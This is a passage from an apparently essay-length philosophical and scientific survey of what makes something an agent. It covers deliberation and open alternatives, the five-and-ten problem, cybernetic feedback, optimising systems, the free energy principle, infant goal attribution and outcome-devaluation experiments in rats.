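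Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, thinks that the assumption is more modest. He describes a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether anything will cause the hiker to choose one branch over the other, and the hiker replies that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes the words "as far as he can tell" seriously. On his analysis, people treat an action as open when they presume two things:

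- They would do it if they chose to, and otherwise not.
- Nothing they believe settles whether they will do it.

Both parts are necessary. Kapitan's example is Nadia, who goes into an ice cream shop knowing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. She also knows it would give her a horrible rash, and she dislikes the taste. She believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it. By contrast, someone in a room with a door they believe is locked may have no idea whether it will fly open at eleven o'clock, but they can't deliberate about opening it then, because they don't think their choice would make any difference.

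Suppose an astrologer convinces Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream, that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain one, without telling her which. If deliberation required her to believe that nothing had yet determined her choice about any of the flavours, she couldn't deliberate and would have to leave without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree. She is hungry, she knows what she likes, and she will get whichever flavour she picks. The astrologer's news gives her no reason to rule out any particular flavour. Determinists are in much the same position, since they believe that whatever they do is already determined but have no belief about which option that is.

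Kapitan concedes that his opponents may not share this intuition and that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter. His account describes what deliberators presume, so it leaves open whether their options are real. The chip doesn't have even presumed options, because a thing without beliefs can't presume that either side of a peg is open.

### The agent that takes five dollars

If openness depends on what an agent believes, then an agent that knew too much about itself would have no options. Kapitan accepts that an omniscient being could not deliberate. A simple computer program with access to its own code can have the same problem, because it may be able to prove what it will do.

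Suppose a program can prove that it will take action A and not action B. Assuming that it takes B contradicts what it has proved, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it can prove both that B would make it rich and that B would ruin it. Probabilities don't help either. The probability of a result given an action is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 for an action that is certain not to occur. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a theory of good decisions for agents that are part of their own environment needs *counterpossibles*, which are statements about what would be true if something logically impossible were true.

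The *five-and-ten problem* shows how badly things can go without them. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out, an agent can take five dollars or ten and cares only about money. It knows its own program and that of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

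If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though this rule sounds foolproof.

The trouble comes from one sentence, which we can call P: "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." Suppose that P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the 5, since 5 is more than 0. The first half of P would then be true, because the universe would pay 5. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, whatever its second part is. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove that much about itself, and Löb's theorem does the rest. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

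□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, it can prove P. The agent therefore proves P and takes the 5. It rejects the 10 because it has proved that the 10 is worthless, but this conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

As Demski and Garrabrant admit, this agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the $10 whenever it finds no proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action it shows is better. In this universe, that agent would get the $10. But in a harder-to-predict universe with the same payoffs, the sensible proof is longer and the misleading one is hardly any longer, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

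An agent running on a real machine can never be certain what it will do, because its hardware may fail, but this small uncertainty often doesn't help it reason about its options. For example, an agent might nearly always take the left-hand path and go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then expect going right to end in disaster, because a damaged agent would do other mad things too. If it always goes left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty.

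Another remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might be profitable, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But if the agent learned from this to steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in its code and not hire it.

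People take the ten dollars without trouble. Someone might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five," and still see that taking the five would leave them with less. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that we don't yet understand. Their result doesn't contradict Drescher's point about addition, because the agent's calculation does determine what it takes. But the agent has no sensible way to calculate what would happen if it took the ten.

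### Choices treated as if they had no causes

The right answer is obvious to anyone looking at the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because whoever sets the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so one can substitute different agents and see which does best. McCarthy made much the same division when he cut the lines leaving one part of a machine. Schwarz argues in *The Mystery of Agency* that people also make this division whenever they think about what someone should do.

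His example is Jack, who needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. It would be absurd to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. Nor should he avoid it for fear that only a brain tumour could have made him do such a thing. We reason forward from the choice to its effects and ignore what might have led to it, as though the choice had come from nowhere. (This resembles the interventions that scientists use to test for causes.)

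Determinism makes this hard to do consistently. Schwarz imagines Jocasta, who believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does. She wants only to tell the truth, so she says yes, which is clearly the right choice given what she believes. But on the philosopher David Lewis's account of such statements, if she had said no, the past would have been the same and the laws different, so "no" would have been true. Cian Dorr and others keep the laws and change the past instead. That deals with this question, but it causes trouble if someone asks Jocasta about a past event that would have been different if she had said no. To get the sensible answer every time, we want to keep both the past and the laws fixed, but then her reply can't change.

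Schwarz approaches the puzzle by asking how one might build a robot. Suppose current in a red wire normally lifts the robot's left arm. If the robot is next to a wall, the same current presses the arm against it, so "lift the arm" is a poor description of what the robot is choosing. Schwarz would give the robot a set of basic commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and a database of what tends to follow each one in different circumstances. The database would contain nothing about what leads to a command. Otherwise the robot might choose X₂ because it preferred the past that went with that command, even though it has no influence over the past.

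In the robot's database, X₂ doesn't stand for a current in a wire or any other physical event. The robot can therefore suppose that it chooses X₂ without contradicting anything it believes about the past or the laws of nature. To the robot, its commands would seem to come from outside the causal order, although they have ordinary physical causes. Schwarz calls these uncaused choices fictions and suspects that people evolved to think in roughly this way, but he offers no experiment to show it. Still, the design explains how a chooser can consider an action it will never take, without first imagining a break in those laws. This explanation doesn't apply to the chip, which contains no commands and no record of what would follow from them.

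Drescher thinks we can have a choice about things we don't cause. If the world is deterministic and he raises his right hand now, then a billion years ago the universe was in a state that would lead to his raising it. He didn't cause that state and can't change it. Yet he thinks he has as much choice about it as about his hand, because if he were to keep his hand down, the earlier state would have been different. Schwarz wants his robot to ignore this kind of connection.

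The disagreement matters in Newcomb's problem, which Drescher discusses. You may take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box that holds a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has already simulated your decision and put a million dollars in the closed box only if the simulation took that box alone. Someone who considers only the effects of each action takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and the clear box adds a thousand dollars. Drescher takes the closed box alone, because if he were to do so, the million would be there. People who think like him leave with more money. Their opponents reply that the game puts rational people at a disadvantage, as an exam would if it gave marks only for wrong answers. Drescher finds this reply suspect because, unlike the exam candidate, the player knows the rules in advance.

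### Are the alternatives real?

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) argues that alternatives exist not only in what a chooser represents. List distinguishes physical possibility from *agential* possibility. If physics is deterministic, a complete physical description of the commuter and the street fixes what happens next. A description of the commuter as an agent is much coarser. It might include the commuter's beliefs about the weather and dislike of wet books, but not the position of every atom. Many arrangements of atoms fit that description, and if some lead to a walk and others to the bus, both actions are possible at the level of agents. List thinks we should take this level seriously because our best theories of human behaviour use it.

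List's view is attractive because it seems to allow that people could have done otherwise in a deterministic world without denying that the past is fixed or that the laws are. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that philosophers who think people could have done otherwise in such a world usually deny one or the other, which many other philosophers find unacceptable.

List's critics doubt that the levels are so independent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent level too. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* presents an "atomic slit case" meant to show that physical facts are relevant to what an agent can do. The commuter example shows why one might worry, since both actions fit the coarse description, but only one follows from the commuter's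 exact physical state.

The chip raises a further problem. "A chip has just reached the third peg" is also a coarse description, and it fits both chips that will go left and chips that will go right. If having several futures at a coarse level were enough, the chip would have alternatives at every peg. List can reply that no good theory of falling chips treats them as agents, but then something other than the alternatives distinguishes the chip from the commuter. List and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, discuss a widely held view that could explain the difference. On this view, free will also requires choices that the agent intentionally endorses, as opposed to ones that are "just indeterministically picked". The chip doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't endorse anything.

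Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that to act is to settle something that was open until then, such as whether one's arm goes up. On her view, coarse descriptions and planning labels both miss this. If determinism were true, the distant past would already have settled everything, leaving nothing for anyone to settle. Determinism would therefore rule out all agency, not only human free will. She thinks many animals are agents, so she concludes that determinism is false. In support, she draws on developmental psychology to argue that everyone shares a core concept of agency, which emerges early in childhood, helps us tell animate things from inanimate ones, and essentially involves settling.

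Steward could deny that the chip is an agent even if its bounces were random. Its path would then be open at each peg, but chance would settle it. On her view, however, the commuter in a deterministic world would be no more an agent than the chip is, so the existence of agents depends heavily on physics. Yet if physicists proved that the laws were deterministic, few people would decide that no cat had ever chased a mouse. They would be more likely to decide that chasing had never required an open future. Schwarz agrees with Steward that people implicitly picture their choices as undetermined, but he has no hope that the picture is true. Even if children do think of agents as settling things, that is evidence about the concept of an agent, which the world may not match.

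Someone who denies that the future is open can keep a weaker form of Steward's requirement, on which earlier events may settle what the commuter does as long as they do so through the commuter's action instead of bypassing the commuter. But earlier events also settle where the chip lands through the chip itself, by way of its speed and spin. The weaker requirement therefore separates the commuter from the chip only if those events must work through something the chip lacks, such as a comparison of what would follow from each option.

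## Is it enough to reach the same end by different routes?

The commuter may differ from the chip in more than comparing options. The habitual walker compares nothing on a normal morning, but will take the next street and still arrive if workmen close the usual one. A chip nudged aside at the third peg lands in a different slot. This suggests the criterion that an agent can vary its means to reach the same end, which doesn't require lookahead.

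### Romeo and the iron filings

James (1918) gave the idea its classic form in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also takes a straight line to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her.

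James's other pair is a stream of air bubbles and a frog, both at the bottom of a pail of water. If someone lowers an upturned jar full of water over them, the bubbles rise and lodge under its base, although moving a short way down to the rim would free them. The frog also swims up and hits the glass, but it then explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

The test is to change the conditions and see whether the system still reaches the same end by acting differently. Romeo does, while the filings keep doing the same thing and end up somewhere different. An observer can run this test without knowing anything about Romeo's brain, so it is much easier to apply than a definition in terms of models and scores. The frog also does something harder than keep trying, because it has to move away from the air to reach it.

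James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as the mark of mind, and he also thought that Romeo's idea of the end helps to determine what Romeo does. But an animal can pass the behavioural test even when it is doubtful whether it has any ideas. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger for the right leg would never have moved the left, and concluded that the frog had been moving for a purpose all along.

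James reported this argument without endorsing it. In his next chapter he compared the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack, whose legs twitch when someone pulls its string. We can also explain the use of the left foot without a purpose, because the acid is still there and a second reflex may take over when the first has failed to remove it. From outside, a creature with one purpose may look the same as a creature with several reflexes, at least until the second creature has no more reflexes to try.

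### Purpose as feedback

Engineers later built machines that could do something similar. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that act to close the gap between how things are and a goal.

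*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour by what an outside observer can see. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hold that not every machine is purposeful in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement leads to no final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, because its steering depends on where the target is.

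*Negative feedback* guides the torpedo, meaning that the gap between its position and its goal controls what it does next. A thermostat is the simplest example, though their paper doesn't discuss it. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 18.

1. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, 18 degrees.
2. A comparator subtracts this from the target and gets an error of 2 degrees.
3. Because the error is positive, the device turns on the heating.
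4. The room warms up, the sensor gives a new reading, and the loop starts again. When the error reaches zero, the heating goes off.

In some systems the size of the error matters as well as its direction. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a car on cruise control going 70 miles an hour when the driver has set it to 65. The error signal indicates both that the car must slow down and by how much.

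The thermostat's feedback loop doesn't represent why the room is cold. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, and it would do the same for a hard frost or a hole in the roof. The great advantage of feedback over lookahead is that a feedback device only needs to measure the result, while a planner has to foresee the open window or at least model its effects.

A machine guided by feedback can overcorrect. If it is following a moving light, it may swing too far when the light turns, get a stronger signal to turn back, and swing too far the other way, until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control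 this feedback. If they were right, people use feedback to carry out ordinary actions, though deciding on those actions may involve more.

Correcting a movement along the way can't fully account for purpose, even in simple acts. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no report from its eyes could correct the movement once it has started. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need some signal from the goal at some time. The snake gets that signal only before it strikes. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction, running towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The paper treats prediction as a refinement of purpose,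 not as a condition of it.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950), whose view of deliberation Kapitan rejected, objected to nearly every step of the 1943 paper's argument. That paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object would be behaving if other things moved around it.

His more damaging examples concern goals. If a goal is just a final condition in which one thing becomes correlated with another, then a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a goal, and weighting a roulette wheel makes it purposeful. The definition also seems to exclude some goals. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, but there may have been no Grail for them to be correlated with or to receive signals from. Even the torpedo's goal is unclear, since it could be the ship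 or the sinking of the ship, which hasn't happened yet.

In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the original paper. They still held that a purpose should be recognised from the act, not from speculation about what is inside the actor. They also allowed that purposeful behaviour can be passive, and accepted both the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples.

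The broken clock is easy to exclude. If someone repairs it and sets it going, it won't stop at midnight again, so midnight was never its goal. The weighted wheel is harder to exclude because it does keep returning to the same number, just as the compass needle keeps returning to north. Anyone who judges by behaviour alone has to count both the wheel and the needle as purposeful, as Rosenblueth and Wiener did.

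The Grail is a harder case. A thermostat in a freezing barn may never get the air to 20 degrees, but it is clearly set to 20 degrees, because the setting is there in the device. The knights presumably had something similar in their heads. This is a good answer to Taylor, but it identifies the goal by looking inside the device or the person, so it gives up the idea of inferring purposes from behaviour. Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps unspoken, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk later defended the feedback analysis of purpose against Taylor, and argued that evolution explains how natural feedback systems come to exist but is not itself purposeful.

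A more exact account of goals helps with some of these cases. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, starts from situations in which an animal is so placed and so built that doing a certain thing would soon get it a certain result. The result G is a goal of the animal if this generalisation is reliable:

For any action a, whenever doing a would get it G, it does a, if it physically can.

An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would get it food and climb when climbing would. Bennett also requires that no single mechanism account for all the cases, which counts against the thermostat. On this account, the goal is a pattern across many actions, so it doesn't matter whether any one of them succeeds or whether the animal ever comes to rest.

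### The ball, the river and the thermostat

Alex Flint, a researcher in artificial intelligence, dropped the language of goals and asked only where a physical system tends to end up. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* by three features:

- It can start from any of a wide range of configurations, called the basin of attraction.
- From all of them it tends to move into a much smaller set, the target configurations.
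- It still does so if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts to correct the damage, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. By contrast, a satellite knocked into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap doesn't correct disturbances either. It keeps water in a bottle, but a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

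A ball in a bowl reaches the same end by different routes. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the sides it is placed, even if someone pushes it as it rolls. But a ridge across the slope would stop it, as the card stops the filings. Flint imagines adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom of a valley, and which lifts it over any barrier. He sees no sharp line between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, only a gradual increase in the range of disturbances that the system can overcome.

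The river meets James's test better than the ball does. Its basin of attraction is all the places in the hills where rain may fall, and its target is the sea. When a logjam forces the river into a new channel, the conditions and the route change but the end stays the same, so on a literal reading of the test, the river behaves like Romeo.

By Bennett's formula, reaching the sea is not the river's goal, because if it were, the river would take whichever course led there. Water takes the steepest way down, even where that leads to a basin with no outlet and a gentler slope would lead to the sea. The Jordan, for example, runs into the Dead Sea and evaporates. Water follows the slope, and most rivers reach the ocean because most slopes happen to lead there. A river also can't do what James's frog did. It climbs a barrier only when more water comes in behind it, and it never runs uphill for a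 while to reach a better valley on the other side.

A room with a heater and a thermostat returns to 20 degrees after someone has opened a window, so the three together form an optimising system. But the thermostat can only run the heater for longer or shorter periods, and it has no other way to warm the room if the heater breaks. The river has a much greater variety of routes than the thermostat does.

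The thermostat's advantage is that its end is easy to change. Flint calls this *retargetability*, meaning that a very small change to the system gives it a different target but leaves it just as robust. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 does this for the thermostat, and changing a few memory cells would do it for the robot. No comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different part of the bowl. Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent.

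| System | It recovers from | It fails because of | A tiny change gives it a new end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | A push | A ridge across the slope | No |
| River | A logjam | A basin where water evaporates as fast as it arrives | Not usually |
| Room with thermostat | An open window | A broken heater | Yes, at the dial |
| Valley with ball and robot | A ridge across the slope | A fault in the robot's code | Yes, in the robot's memory |

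Retargetability isn't enough to make something an agent either. A railway worker can send a runaway wagon to a different town by moving a lever slightly, but the wagon, like the ball, is not an agent.

Whether something counts as part of an optimising system also depends on the target, which we have some freedom to choose. The chip on its board doesn't count if the target is one particular slot, because a nudge sends it elsewhere. It does count if the target is the whole bottom row, which it reaches from any starting point and after any nudge. *Defining optimization* notes that optimising systems still have no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

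López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that returning to a preferred state is not enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If every such system is an agent, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes a cell, which produces its own standards, from a device whose user supplies them.

Flint can agree with most of this, because he treats goal-directed agents as only a subset of optimising systems. A tree is an optimising system, since it will grow a new trunk if it is cut down to the base, but it isn't a goal-directed agent, because no part of it is steering the rest. His definition applies to the whole of a closed system, such as the valley together with the ball. So even if the room, the heater and the thermostat form an optimising system, it doesn't follow that the thermostat is what acts. Flint thinks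 that questions about which part is doing the optimising often have no answer, but someone who wants to know what an agent is can't easily avoid them.

A critical review of Flint's essay proposes that agency is optimisation plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any world in a whole class of them without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat turns the cooler on and keeps it on however cold the room gets. A person who got cold water from a tap marked "hot" would soon try the other tap. The learning requirement excludes the ball, the river and the ordinary thermostat. It may exclude too much, since an animal that lived entirely by inborn habits would never be an agent, even while finding its way round an obstacle to its food.

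### Moving shapes

People recognise agents by seeing them keep an end and vary the means, whatever the faults of this as a definition, and they need very little else. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around and inside a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Asked to describe what happened, all but one viewer described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other.

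The film contained many cues, including self-started movement and something that looked like a quarrel, so it can't show which mattered. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues isolated one in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995). They showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one, met a barrier between them, and jumped over it to make contact. They repeated it until the infants grew bored and looked away sooner. Then they removed the barrier and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight across, which the infants had never seen it do.

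Infants generally look longer at what they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which was new. If they had learned only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. They seem to have expected the circle to reach the same end by the most direct route now available. A second group had watched the same jump when the barrier was out of the way and the circle had no reason to jump. Those infants showed no such preference, so the result wasn't due to a general fascination with jumping.

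Later experiments tested younger infants and used simpler displays. In 1999, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues reported that nine-month-olds responded as the one-year-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. They also reported that infants could interpret the movement as goal-directed without cues such as self-started motion. In 2008, Csibra found that infants of six and a half months would attribute a goal to a moving box, as long as it varied its approach slightly while still taking efficient paths. He concluded that this kind of variation is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent, more important than looking like a person or an animal.

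These experiments are good evidence about how people spot agents, but the circle on the screen is not an agent. It jumped because an animator had drawn it jumping. If someone had held a ruler against the screen as a new barrier, the circle would have passed underneath without changing course. The infants saw a few cases in which the movement suited the obstacle and assumed that it would suit other obstacles too. That assumption is usually right for people and animals. The circle fails James's test because its route did not depend on what was in its way.

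### Anything that lasts

The thermostat has a set point that somebody chose. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* applies a similar idea to anything that persists, even if nobody chose a set point for it. A living fish spends nearly all its time in water, at certain temperatures, with certain amounts of salt in its blood. It keeps returning to a small number of the states its matter could be in. We can call these its expected states and describe the fish as acting to stay in them. "Expected" here means only that the states are probable for a thing of that kind, not that the fish expects anything.

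The theory measures how unexpected a sensory state s is by its *surprise*, −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of finding the system in that state. A state with a probability of 0.95 has a surprise of about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. The system can't work out these probabilities directly, so the theory has it reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. This is the free energy:

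F = −ln p(s) + D

D is zero or more, and measures how far the system's estimate of what is causing its sensations falls short of the best estimate. A person who feels cold can reduce D by realising that the window must be open, or reduce the surprise by closing the window, so perception and action can both lower the sum of surprise and D.

The description applies too easily, because it fits anything that lasts. Suppose that a candle flame stands upright 95 per cent of the time and bends 4 per cent of the time. When a draught bends it, the surprise of its state rises from 0.05 to about 3.2, then falls back when the flame straightens. We could describe the flame as acting to stay in its expected states, but we got the probabilities by watching where it spends its time, so of course it tends to go back there.

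López-Díaz and Gershenson, citing Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, observe that such descriptions may fit pendulums and power grids as well as candles and organisms. We therefore can't use them to tell which of these systems produce their own boundaries and depend on their own activity to keep existing. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the theory draws the boundary between a system and its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, which began as a feature of statistical models and is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. They argue that finding a Markov blanket in a model of a system doesn't show that the system itself has a real boundary, let alone that it makes inferences about what lies beyond it.

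Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, bring out another difference between the flame and an agent. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the chooser can't see the whole state of the world.) In the original work on the free energy principle, the model attributed to a system comes from its actual surroundings, so it can't be wrong about them. But an agent can act sensibly on a false belief, like a commuter who carries an umbrella all day because of a mistaken forecast. Biehl and Virgo therefore use two different tests. The first is whether each internal state can be assigned a belief so that every new input changes the belief exactly as probability theory requires. The second is whether the system then does what is best according to that belief and some goal. The beliefs have to be consistent, but they can be false. Returning to a usual state is no longer enough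 to make something an agent, though the result now depends a good deal on which beliefs and goals an interpreter is allowed to assign.

Defenders of the free energy principle have two replies to the candle example. Friston has compared the principle to that of least action in physics, which describes the motion of thrown balls and planets alike. Covering candles is no flaw in such a general principle, but it then does no more to identify agents than the law of gravity does. The second reply, in *The Markov Blankets of Life* (2018) by Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues, distinguishes grades of active inference. When two pendulum clocks on the same beam synchronize, the paper counts this as "mere" active inference, in which each clock responds only to the other's present influence. Organisms do more, because their models extend over time and cover the consequences of actions they haven't yet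 taken. This distinction would exclude the clocks and the candle, but only by requiring the lookahead that this criterion was supposed to do without.

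## Which animals look ahead, and how can anyone tell?

Looking ahead would distinguish a planning animal from a candle flame, but it is much harder to observe than a change of route. Unlike a person, who can report having pictured a wet walk, a rat can't explain why it turned left. Researchers therefore need situations in which an animal that looks ahead would act differently from one that doesn't.

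### Four kinds of creature

Dennett sorted creatures by how they discover which behaviour works. *Darwinian creatures* have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour is bad. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try things out during their lives and repeat whatever brings a reward. They learn to avoid a cliff only after falling off it or getting a fright at the edge. *Popperian creatures* try things out in an inner model first, so they can reject a bad idea without suffering for it. As the philosopher Karl Popper put it, our theories can then die in our stead. Drescher's simulated creature is of this kind. *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools they get from others, especially language.

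Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett sometimes requires only that an animal use information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries, so fish qualify. But classical conditioning, by which Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food, can do that much filtering, and even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can be conditioned in this way. Godfrey-Smith would require the animal to filter behaviours by working out what would happen if it tried them. People can do this. Some mammals and birds may be able to as well, but he thinks it isn't completely clear that any other animals can.

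He also doubts that these abilities form a single ladder. The lower rungs seem to be in order, since the animals known to learn from the results of their own actions can also learn that one event predicts another, while many animals seem capable only of the latter. Higher up, an animal may have one ability without the others. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It might learn to look for fruit whenever the wind blows, or it might realise that it could shake the branch itself. When researchers gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box with a similar shortcut, the crows didn't find it, but two-year-old children did. Bees can learn the rule "choose the larger one" and apply it to objects they have never seen, but may not understand causes in this way. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate. If he is right, cleverness in one respect is little evidence that an animal looks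 ahead, so lookahead needs its own tests.

### Spoiling the reward

The classic test is *outcome devaluation*. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Later the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

The test must withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing now brings something nasty. Without them, the rat will press less only if it combines two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are horrible. Suppose pressing was worth 5 to the rat before it fell ill. If the rat stored only that number, the number is still 5 and the rat will keep pressing. If it works out the value of pressing from the value of the pellets, it will press less.

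In Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), all the rats pressed a lever for one food and got another without pressing. Illness then taught the experimental group to dislike the food they had pressed for, and the control group to dislike the other food. In two experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. Illness alone can't explain this, because later tests confirmed that both groups had developed about equally strong aversions.

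Whether the rats had tasted the food again after falling ill turned out to matter. In the 1981 work, eating was followed by illness several times, so the rats could discover that they no longer liked the pellets. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe later experiments in which thirsty rats fell ill only once. Those rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again.

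Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 rats to do two things in order, such as pull a chain and then press a lever, to get sucrose. Each rat then got an injection that made it ill. Half got it immediately and half got it six hours later, when they were unlikely to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but didn't affect the second.

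Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a process like Pavlov's conditioning, which can work without foresight. So when a rat stops performing the action that comes just before the food, we can't assume that it looked ahead. The first action gives better evidence of foresight. It also suggests that a rat's model can correctly predict the sucrose while the score it gives the sucrose is out of date. People do something similar when they order a dish that once made them ill and feel queasy only when it arrives.

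A 2026 experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, supports the claim that the value of the expected result drives the action. Before each test, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavoured drink they had earned by pressing a lever or a drink of a different flavour. After limited training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the earned flavour than when they had filled up on the other. Every mouse took both tests and drank similar amounts each time, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

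Training can remove this sensitivity. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats with 16 training sessions but not in rats with 31. Psychologists usually call the pressing that persists after long training a habit. But devaluation also made no difference in rats with only two or eight sessions. A rat that keeps pressing for a devalued food may therefore be acting out of habit, or it may not yet have learned what the lever does.

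In the basic experiment, a rat can only press the lever or not press it, so the result provides little evidence about whether rats compare several options. Rescorla's version tests this better because his rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one of which earned pellets and the other sucrose. After he spoiled one of these rewards, the rats did less of the action that had produced it. We would expect this if they were choosing between expected results, though the simpler process near the food could also have contributed.

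### The rat at the fork

Rats sometimes stop at a fork in a maze and look one way and then the other before they set off. Psychologists call this *vicarious trial and error*, and Edward Tolman thought the rat was sampling the outcome of each option from memory. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, he divided the behavior's development into three phases. At first rats choose more or less at random and don't pause. Then they pause a great deal while their choices improve. Once they are choosing about as well as they can, they stop pausing.

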